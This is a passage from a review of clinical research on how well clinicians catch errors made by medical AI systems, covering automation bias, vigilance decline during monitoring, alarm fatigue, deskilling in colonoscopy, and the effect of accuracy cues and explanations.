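In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), residents in breast imaging chose the right management for 84.0% of simulated cases when the AI's risk estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was wrong. Diagnostic accuracy also fell when the estimate was wrong, mainly among residents early in their training, which is consistent with earlier findings on experience. Ashoo describes another 2026 simulation in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information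 from GPT-4o and did no better when more was at stake for the patient.

STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system suggested where to cut with an overlay on the image. The 19 surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (60.6%). They accepted 76.9% of the correct overlays and rejected the other 23.1%, which were false overrides.

The surgeons accepted right overlays 16 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The larger this gap, the stronger the evidence a surgeon's approval gives that an overlay is right. If there were no gap, approval would be no evidence at all. The surgeons made the right choice 65.4% of the time overall, which implies that about 31% of all the overlays were wrong. Among the overlays they accepted, about 26% were wrong.

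Some specialists rely much less on AI. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, contrasts its results with those of a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists by Küper and colleagues. The dermatologists classified skin images, a task central to their specialty, and mostly trusted their own judgment. The pilot's participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones.

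These results concern errors of commission, but errors of omission can be just as serious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so the error started before any conscious decision to trust the system.

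### Comparisons with clinicians working alone

To tell whether wrong advice does harm or just helps less than right advice, researchers need to know how clinicians perform without any advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) measured this baseline in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a study of 457 clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians estimated whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's acute breathing failure. They judged two cases unaided and six with an AI model's predictions.

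A standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A systematically biased model, one that keeps making the same kind of mistake, lowered it by 11.3 points. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) point out in *From model failure to system harm* that explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians.

The harm from a biased prediction was thus about two and a half times the benefit from a standard one. If both effects carried over to practice, they would cancel out when about 28% of predictions were biased (0.28 × 11.3 ≈ 0.72 × 4.4). Below that share, clinicians would be more accurate on average with the AI than without it, although patients who got a biased prediction would still be worse off.

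In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI they had been told was 96% accurate. The AI's actual accuracy was 90% in the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and 0% in the last ten.

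The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers, so they gave the AI's wrong answer in about 42% of the final cases. Half of the participants classified each recording themselves before they saw the AI's answer. Their unaided accuracy did not decline, so the recordings had not become harder for them, and they had switched from correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's.

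Only six of the 48 said afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed some. A real malfunction might develop more slowly or be less complete, but a clinic can't count on its reviewers to report one.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a study whose setup was closer to an ordinary appointment. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, the assistant produced diagnoses in the background that the doctor never saw.

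The researchers chose difficult cases but planted no errors. The AI's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. Doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 cases (57%) when they could see it and in 19 of 47 cases (40%) when they couldn't.

Without the comparison with hidden suggestions, the full 57% would have looked like automation bias. Much of the agreement probably arose because an unusual illness that misleads an AI will often mislead a doctor too. After adjustment, seeing the wrong suggestion raised the rate of agreement by 17 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 36.8, so it may have made no difference. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

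Even without automation bias, a reviewer's own mistakes limit what approval can achieve, because a doctor who would have chosen the wrong drug unaided has no reason to object when the system proposes it. Despite the assistant's errors, doctors were more likely to include the correct diagnosis among their top three when they used it.

### Errors in real care

Researchers can count the errors an AI system makes in a working clinic and see which ones remain after review. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes such a trial in a children's emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents prepared from either standard templates or a draft by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

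Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that had no support in the record, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had spelled out wrongly.

A doctor who has just seen the child may notice at once that a statement is new. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot because it reads like ordinary medical prose. In English notes, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, morphine sulphate or mitral stenosis, and a reader who sees only the full term cannot tell that the original was ambiguous. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an output more as it becomes harder to verify. A reviewer's catch rate for one kind of error may therefore not carry over to another.

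The remaining errors appeared to do little harm. Assessors found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records. The trial took place at one hospital and did not follow the children's health after discharge.

Figures from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya are more worrying. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that reviewers examined 1,469 past patient visits in which a language model had given advice, and judged that it had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 (7.8%). Of those recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in the final documentation.

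The clinicians may not have taken all 67 from the AI, since some may have had the same idea themselves, as in the Spanish simulation. The model's advice also fully removed an existing risk in 118 visits. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events that the investigators attributed to the system.

### Is the bias specific to machines?

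Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that Qazi's trial shows the general effect of wrong information on reasoning, rather than a bias specific to machines. A misleading referral letter or a colleague's confident wrong guess can have the same effect. Once someone has suggested pneumonia, the doctor looks for signs of pneumonia and gives less thought to a clot in the lung. Qazi's trial can't rule out this explanation, because every wrong suggestion in it came from ChatGPT.

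The same is true of the other experiments. In Jabbour's study, clinicians were less accurate with a biased prediction than when unaided, but a biased colleague might have done as much damage. The hidden suggestions in the Spanish study separate errors that doctors adopted from errors they would have made anyway, but they don't show whether a colleague's suggestions would have had the same effect.

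To separate the effect of automation bias from that of wrong information in general, researchers would have to give two groups of physicians identical wrong suggestions, telling one group that they came from an AI and the other that they came from a human colleague. A third group would receive no suggestions and serve as the baseline. Suppose the baseline group diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, the colleague group 66% and the AI group 62%. Wrong information in general would then account for 14 of the 18 percentage points lost in the AI group, and the belief that it came from an AI would account for the other four.

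Both groups would also need some correct suggestions. If physicians followed the AI more often than the colleague whether it was right or wrong, they would be giving its advice more weight. If they followed its wrong suggestions more often but its correct ones equally often, they would be checking the AI's suggestions less carefully.

The physicians would also have to believe that the colleague and the AI had equally good records. Schlicker's participants had heard that their AI was 96% accurate, which was more accurate than they were. It is reasonable to rely heavily on such a source, at least until the evidence contradicts it. A trial that compared a highly accurate AI with an unknown colleague would measure this reasonable trust along with any bias. The trial would also need many more than 44 physicians, because Qazi's estimate was uncertain by almost six points in either direction and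 the effect of the label could be smaller than that.

The disagreement is partly about how to define automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues define it as a tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems, which implies a comparison with suggestions from people. The broader definition covers any acceptance of an automated output without enough scrutiny, even if the doctor would have been equally careless with a colleague's suggestion.

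If a doctor approves lisinopril despite a dangerous potassium level, the harm to the patient is the same whether the doctor trusted the machine too much or settled on the first answer they saw. A clinic can use the experimental results to estimate how many wrong renewals its reviewers will approve under either explanation.

The cause matters more when a clinic tries to reduce the number of wrong outputs its doctors approve. If doctors trust machines too much, it may help to remind them how often the system is wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested cues intended to make physicians match their scrutiny to the AI's accuracy. If any early suggestion distorts doctors' reasoning, reminders about AI would not address the cause. Having a junior doctor write the drafts would not address it either, because the senior doctor checking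 them would be open to the same effect. The safer arrangement would then be the one whose drafts contained fewer serious errors.

### Planted errors are more common than real ones

The experiments differ in how often the output was wrong, as well as in how often clinicians let it through.

| Output | How often it was wrong | Wrong outputs that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients, simulated | 22% of drafts, planted | 67% |
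| Incision overlays, experimental | About 31% | 61% |
| Diagnoses in simulated consultations | 36% of consultations with visible AI, not planted | 57%, against 40% with the AI hidden |
| Heart sounds, last block | 100%, planted | 42% |
| Discharge summaries, unsupported statements | 22 in 58 drafts, not planted | 18% |
| Discharge summaries, wrong abbreviations | 22 in 58 drafts, not planted | 73% |
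| Advice in Kenyan clinics | Harmful in 7.8% of visits, not planted | 58%, judged by the final notes |

The last column mixes different measures, so small differences between the rows mean little. In Qazi's trial, half of the recommendations in the treatment group were wrong, and in Dratsch's, 30% of the suggestions were wrong after the first ten. No clinic would keep a system that got one prescription in five wrong. Models have improved, so even the Kenyan rate is high by current standards. In the AMIE clinic study, supervisors had to correct one factual mistake in 100 conversations, although they may have missed others.

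Small errors are still common in some settings. The children's discharge drafts contained 44 errors of just two kinds in 58 documents, and none of the errors that remained was serious. The rates of planted errors are unrealistic mainly because those errors were both frequent and dangerous.

Researchers plant many errors because studying rare ones takes many more reviews. In Biro's study, 20 physicians each reviewed four wrong drafts, which gave 80 chances to catch an error in 360 reviews. If only 1% of the drafts had been wrong, the study would have needed 8,000 reviews, or 400 from each physician, for the same 80 chances.

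Clinicians would probably miss a larger share of errors if errors were rarer. A reviewer who has approved 300 correct renewals in a row expects the next one to be correct too, and is usually right. Biro and colleagues suggest that this had already begun in their study, since complacency grows with a system's reliability and most of their drafts were fine. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that radiologists in Dratsch's experiment spent less time on each mammogram as the session went on, though they may just have become faster with practice. The errors that remain in a better system may also be harder to see. The emergency doctors caught most of the invented facts but missed most of the abbreviation mistakes, so if developers removed invented facts first, reviewers would be left with the errors they are more likely to miss.

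Rarer errors could also be easier to catch. When a system's renewals nearly always follow the same pattern, an odd one stands out. A doctor who seldom disagrees with the system may open the record each time it happens, but may stop bothering if it happens ten times a day. Reviewers who don't have to correct half the drafts also have more time and energy for the one that needs it.

Schlicker's experiment gives some evidence that frequent errors often fail to put people on their guard. Fewer than half of the participants noticed that the system had gone from 90% right to always wrong. Everyone experienced the same steady decline, so the study doesn't show how people would do with a system that had a low, constant error rate from the start. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign reviewers to different error rates and keep them working long enough for the rare errors to appear.

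The experimental setting can also bias the results in either direction. Doctors who know they are in a study of AI may read more carefully than usual because they suspect planted errors, or less carefully because they know that missing one won't harm a patient.

A clinic can still estimate the consequences under different assumptions. If it handled 1,000 renewals a week, 22% were wrong and reviewers missed 67% of those, as in Biro's study, about 147 wrong prescriptions would reach pharmacies each week. If 1% were wrong and reviewers missed the same share, about seven would. Even if reviewers became complacent and missed 95%, only nine or ten would. The drop in the system's error rate would prevent far more wrong prescriptions than the drop in vigilance would add.

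On the same figures, reviewers spend much more time per caught error when errors are rare. At three minutes a case, they spend 50 hours a week on the 1,000 renewals. With a 22% error rate, they stop about 73 wrong prescriptions a week, or one for every 41 minutes of review. At 1%, they stop about three a week if they are as vigilant as Biro's physicians, or one for roughly every 15 hours of a doctor's time. If they miss 95% of the errors, they stop one every two weeks, after 100 hours of checking.

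## Missed problems during monitoring: attention, alarms and lost skill

A supervisor has to notice the rare wrong action while the system keeps acting, without being asked to decide on any of them. A reviewer who approves a wrong prescription has seen it on the screen and been asked for a decision. In the AMIE clinic study, the supervising physicians mainly observed, and they spoke up about only three of the 100 conversations.

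A supervisor's attention may drift, or the supervisor may have learned to ignore the alarm that signals the problem. Both lengthen the time to notice in the timing condition. A supervisor who does notice may be too out of practice to take over, which lengthens the time to decide and act. Much of the research on these failures comes from radar rooms and flight simulators, so it is only a rough guide to clinical AI.

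### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched for blips marking German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to stay alert, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of monitoring research written with tank crews in mind.

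Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock-like dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. Later experiments with many other tasks found the same pattern, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

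*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, compares results from three laboratories where about 30 signals appeared each hour. In one, the share of signals detected fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

Researchers still disagree about why detections fall. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out signals from noise, offers two explanations. The watcher may become less able to tell a real problem from normal activity. This ability is called sensitivity, or d′, and is measured as the distance between the average real problem and the average harmless event, in standard deviations. The watcher may instead start to require more evidence before reporting anything, which is called a change of criterion. A third explanation is that the watcher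 sometimes stops looking.

Suppose a supervisor starts with a d′ of 2 and flags 84% of real problems. Each explanation could account for a fall to 69%, but they predict different numbers of false reports.

| | Real problems flagged | Harmless events flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 84% | 16% |
| Demands more evidence | 69% | 7% |
| Sensitivity falls to 1.5 | 69% | 16% |
| Looks away 18% of the time | 69% | 13% |

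In experiments published in 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became less willing to report a signal (a change of criterion), while Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less able to detect one (a loss of sensitivity). *The vigilance decrement* reports that the dispute continues and that periods of looking away are hard to distinguish from a combination of the other two causes. The cause matters to a hospital because a supervisor who has become too reluctant to report may need feedback on missed problems, while one who has stopped looking needs a break.

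Problems on a hospital ward are much rarer than the signals in these experiments. At the Cleveland Clinic's rates, a technician watching 40 heart patients would see about one emergency team call every 50 hours. People detect a smaller share of signals when they are rare, so a technician might do worse than Mackworth's participants. But large and long-lasting signals are easier to detect, and a heart that has stopped pumping produces a much clearer signal than a pointer's double step.

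Experiments with several displays are also relevant to a supervisor who watches ten AI sessions. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes one in which people watched three displays and their performance declined from the first signal. In others, people watched 6 to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, but they missed many signals throughout. A supervisor's performance may therefore be poor even if it stays steady all day.

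The heart-monitoring experiment with 42 technicians and nurses is the closest clinical test. It varied how many patients were on the screen, but not how long participants watched, so it can't show how much a technician's attention declines over a shift.

### Reliance on automation that usually works

Unlike Mackworth's participants, someone who supervises an AI system can rely on software that is nearly always right, and may check it less as a result. Human-factors researchers call this *complacency*. It resembles automation bias, except that a complacent supervisor may not look at the output at all.

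Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Participants in a flight simulation did some tasks by hand while an automated system, which occasionally failed, handled another. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability caught fewer failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was.

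A later experiment with 12 people produced the same pattern. The automation worked 87.5% of the time for half of them and alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% for the other half. The group with constant reliability monitored poorly even though the automated task was in the middle of the screen, so their poor monitoring was not simply a failure to look to one side.

These failures were still far more frequent than a clinic would accept. *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996) tested a rarer event, a single failure in a 30-minute session. More participants caught it in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Only the group with no task besides monitoring a complex display did equally well in both periods.

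The two lines of research seem to conflict. People in the vigilance experiments got worse at monitoring even when they had nothing else to do, while people in the flight simulations monitored well until they were given other tasks. Differences in the signals and displays may explain this. The flight simulations are a reason not to have a pharmacist monitor automated renewals while answering the phone, but the vigilance experiments suggest that removing the pharmacist's other tasks would not be enough to prevent missed problems.

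None of these participants supervised clinical AI. The closest clinical evidence comes from doctors who use AI to help them examine images. In colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, and AI software can mark suspected ones on the screen. Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. In a letter published alongside van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov interpret this as a sign that doctors wait for the marks instead of searching systematically. That is plausible, but the shorter distance could also reflect a more efficient search.

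### Alarms that are usually false

An alarm can compensate for lapses in attention by signalling when the supervisor needs to look, but only if the supervisor still responds to it. *Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that needed no action.

The Cleveland Clinic's central monitoring service sent each nursing unit about 17 notifications a day, around seven of them about loose leads and other interruptions. Those calls were justified, because a patient with a loose lead is unmonitored, but nurses learned from them that a call from the monitoring room often has nothing to do with the patient's heart.

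Predictive alerts can be much worse. Sánchez describes an independent evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it before anyone outside Epic, its developer, tested it. Across 38,455 hospital stays in one health system, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

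Many of the alerts were false partly because most patients don't have sepsis. The published rates imply that about 66 in every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model caught a third of those (22) and wrongly flagged 17% of the other 934 (159). A nurse who responded to every alert would have found sepsis about one time in eight. If only 10 stays in 1,000 had involved sepsis, the same model would have produced about three true alerts and 168 false ones.

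A hospital could make the sepsis model alert less often by raising its threshold. But under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the model's d′, a measure of how well it separates patients with sepsis from those without, is only about 0.5. Halving its false alerts from 159 to 79 would therefore also cut the true ones from 22 to about 13, and 86% of alerts would still be false. The same limit applies to an AI system that filters alarms. It can remove false alarms without silencing real ones only if it separates the two better than the original alarm did, for example by combining the heart trace with blood pressure. An evaluation of such a system therefore has to count the real emergencies it silences as well as the false alarms it removes.

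People's reactions to false alarms are better studied in aviation. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a paper on automated warnings, reports that high false alarm rates can lead operators to ignore warnings, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. It cites work by Sorkin and Woods showing that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low. If an alarm that is often wrong makes a nurse look at patients less, the ward may be worse off than with no alarm.

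Ignoring a bad alarm can be sensible, however. When a nurse leaves another patient to answer a sepsis alert, the alert is false seven times in eight. Telling nurses to answer every alert faster would take time from patients who need it, so a hospital has to improve the alarm before it can reasonably blame nurses for how they respond.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

A supervisor who notices a problem in time must still be able to do the task the system was doing. People lose skills they don't use, and losing them through reliance on a machine is called *deskilling*. The most discussed clinical evidence for it is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

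Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. They used it on some days and not on others, which let researchers measure how well doctors performed without it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done on days without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

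The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. The rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the fall, doctors missed every adenoma in about 60 more patients per 1,000.

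But Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were tired or hurried. The study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have tested this.

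The later group also had more men, which should have raised the detection rate, and slightly younger patients, which should have lowered it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually good three months may have been followed by more ordinary ones.

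Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies done with AI, which was also below the 28.4% they had achieved before the software was introduced. This is another reason for caution, because an increased workload or a change in patients could have lowered detection rates both with and without AI. Deskilling could also have lowered both rates, if the software made up for only part of the skill the doctors had lost.

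It is also uncertain whether patients were harmed. Doctors found almost the same average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, in both periods. They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they show no sign that doctors were missing the most dangerous growths.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. A doctor who is used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less thoroughly on a day without marks but still know how to search well. A reminder might correct that habit quickly, without the retraining that a lost skill would need.

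### Colonoscopy studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After statistical adjustment, neither group's rate without AI had changed significantly.

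This result is reassuring, but it doesn't contradict the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after doctors had stopped using the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A habit of waiting for the AI's marks could fade once the marks stop for good. The Norwegian measure also left out the smallest polyps, which a less careful search might miss first. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of roughly five percentage points. The less experienced doctors kept learning over the years of the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

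According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), another study followed 53 doctors who kept using AI, covering 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients continued to improve without AI, and the others showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this robust evidence against deskilling but notes that it came from one centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system. Ordinary experience over the three years could also have offset any loss of skill.

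AI might help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

The Polish result is therefore weak evidence that AI erodes doctors' unaided performance, but it is a reason to measure that performance. In their reply to the published letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the work hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials. All the doctors studied kept doing colonoscopies. A supervisor whose system performs the whole task gets much less practice than they did, so studies of colonoscopy may underestimate the loss of skill under live monitoring.

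### Why a safer system is harder to supervise

As a system becomes safer, its supervisors see fewer problems. They then have less reason to expect one and less practice in handling one, and a larger share of the alarms they hear are false. Suppose a hospital has five supervisors who share a post around the clock, and an update reduces their system's dangerous errors from 50 a year to five. The alarm sounds for every dangerous error, and there are also 450 false alarms a year. The share of errors that supervisors miss is an assumption, chosen to show a large loss of vigilance and skill.

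| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors a year | 50 | 5 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 10% | 1% |
| Share of errors the supervisors miss | 10% | 30% |
| Missed errors a year | 5 | 1.5 |
| Errors each supervisor corrects a year | 9 | 0.7 |

As with approval, patients are still better off with the safer system, even though people miss a larger share of its errors. But the override has become less dependable, and a typical supervisor now goes more than a year between corrections. A hospital that found its supervisors caught 90% of errors before the update, and assumed they still would, would overestimate how well its patients are protected.

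The danger is greatest when a system that is normally safe suddenly fails. In the Science Media Centre reactions, the computer scientist Catherine Menon gave the example of a cyber-attack that makes the AI unavailable. Staff would then have to do a task by hand for many patients at once, and some of them would not have done it for months.

No clinical study in the sources above has followed this whole sequence, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Laboratory work shows that people are worse at detecting rare signals. If real events become rarer while false alarms continue at the same rate, a larger share of alarms will be false as a matter of arithmetic. The loss of skill is the least certain step.

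### Alarms, rotation and simulated practice

Defenders of live monitoring reply that alarms can alert staff to problems, shorter shifts can keep them attentive, and simulated emergencies can give them the practice they no longer get from real ones.

Some laboratory evidence supports the use of alarms. During a long watch, people detect sounds more reliably than visual signals, and they do better still when the two come together. But an alarm helps only when the system can detect its own failure. If an AI system misreads a potassium result as normal, nothing triggers an alarm, and the pharmacist must notice the error unprompted.

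Breaks have stronger support, though again from the laboratory. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour rest restored performance, and feedback on missed signals also helped. Urging people to pay attention had no effect. In another experiment reviewed in *The vigilance decrement*, a 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. A hospital would need a second person to monitor during these pauses.

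A different kind of rotation passes the task between the person and the machine. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that this improved people's monitoring of the automation, whether the switch was timed by a model or by the person's own performance. For prescription renewals, a clinic could have the pharmacist prepare some by hand each day. However, the research was done outside medicine, and the manual work takes up some of the time that automation was meant to save.

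Simulation could improve attention as well as skill. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people trained with frequent signals did better later, even when signals had become rare. A hospital might therefore train supervisors on simulated sessions with frequent planted errors before they watch a system that seldom makes one. It is unclear whether the benefit would last through months of uneventful clinical monitoring, since the laboratory tests were far shorter.

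To preserve skill in colonoscopy, van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of how doctors perform with and without it. They compare AI to calculators and autopilots, and argue that losing practice in one part of a task is harmless if doctors put the effort to better use and the hospital preserves the skills they need when the AI fails. But the Polish doctors already practised regularly without AI. After they started using the software, they did 47% of their colonoscopies on days when it was off, and their detection rate on those days was lower than before they had the software. If AI caused that fall, time without AI is not enough to preserve skill, and doctors may also need to be told what they missed.

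## Ways to make human checks more reliable

A clinic can try to help its reviewers and supervisors catch a larger share of errors by testing them, or by changing what they see, when they see it or which cases reach them. Most of these measures suit approval before action better than live monitoring, because they take time that a supervisor may not have.

### Accuracy reminders and traffic lights

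After finding that wrong advice lowered AI-trained physicians' scores, Qazi and colleagues tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. In a similar design, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, both groups received three recommendations with serious planted errors.

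The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a percentage and a traffic light for the particular case, both based on the average of three language models' ratings. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

According to the trial's registry entry, red meant that the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was above that but below 100%, and green that it was 100%. The planned raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 was rating advice from its own model.

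The overall score does not show how much of the gain came from catching the planted errors. Both cues appeared together, so the trial also can't show whether the reminder, the light or the combination helped.

The light can be wrong. A red light on a correct renewal wastes time and may lead to a false override, while a green light on a wrong one gives the doctor another reason to approve it. Suppose again that a clinic has 1,000 renewals a week, ten of them wrong, and that its reviewers miss 67% of the wrong ones without a light. A red-or-green light turns red for eight of the ten. Assume that, with the light, reviewers miss 30% of the wrong renewals marked red and 95% of those marked green.

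| Wrong renewals | Number a week | Missed without the light | Missed with the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked red | 8 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Marked green | 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Total | 10 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

Fewer errors get through overall, but reviewers are more likely to miss the two wrong renewals for which the light did not turn red. With these miss rates, the light reduces errors only if it turns red for more than 43% of the wrong renewals.

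If the light also turns red for 5% of the correct renewals, reviewers see about 58 red lights a week, and only eight mark real errors. Three extra minutes on each would add almost three hours to the 50 hours the clinic already spends on review. Reviewers might also start to ignore red lights because most are false alarms.

The light's value depends on the raters not making the same mistakes as the system they rate. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* makes the same point about human readers of eye photographs, who can correct an AI's errors only if they don't share them. Models may detect planted errors more easily than errors they would have made themselves.

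In live monitoring, a light could show a supervisor which of ten sessions to check first. The trial gives little guidance on this use, because its physicians had about 75 minutes for six written cases and nothing happened to a patient while they read.

### Explanations

An explanation is meant to let a clinician check the AI's reasoning as well as its answer. In the study of 457 clinicians, the explanations were heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the areas of the chest X-ray that most influenced the prediction. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that researchers deliberately trained to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia, but some clinicians still followed the prediction.

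Jabbour and colleagues found that biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The confidence interval for the improvement ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have given no protection. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

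A heatmap shows where the model found its evidence, but a written explanation can also show how it reached its conclusion. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three formats of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and scans. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

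| Format | Average length | AI's first diagnosis correct | Gain over radiologists without AI | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 209 words | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

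The ranges separate cases where the explanation was correct from cases where it was not. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the AI's errors. It helped compared with the ranked list, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often as when the AI gave a diagnosis with almost no explanation. Its advantage over that format seems to come from better AI answers and from radiologists following the correct ones more often. An analysis that adjusted for the AI's accuracy still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but the reasoning had no significant advantage in cases where the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

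The ranked list did the most harm when its first diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that physicians stop considering other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete.

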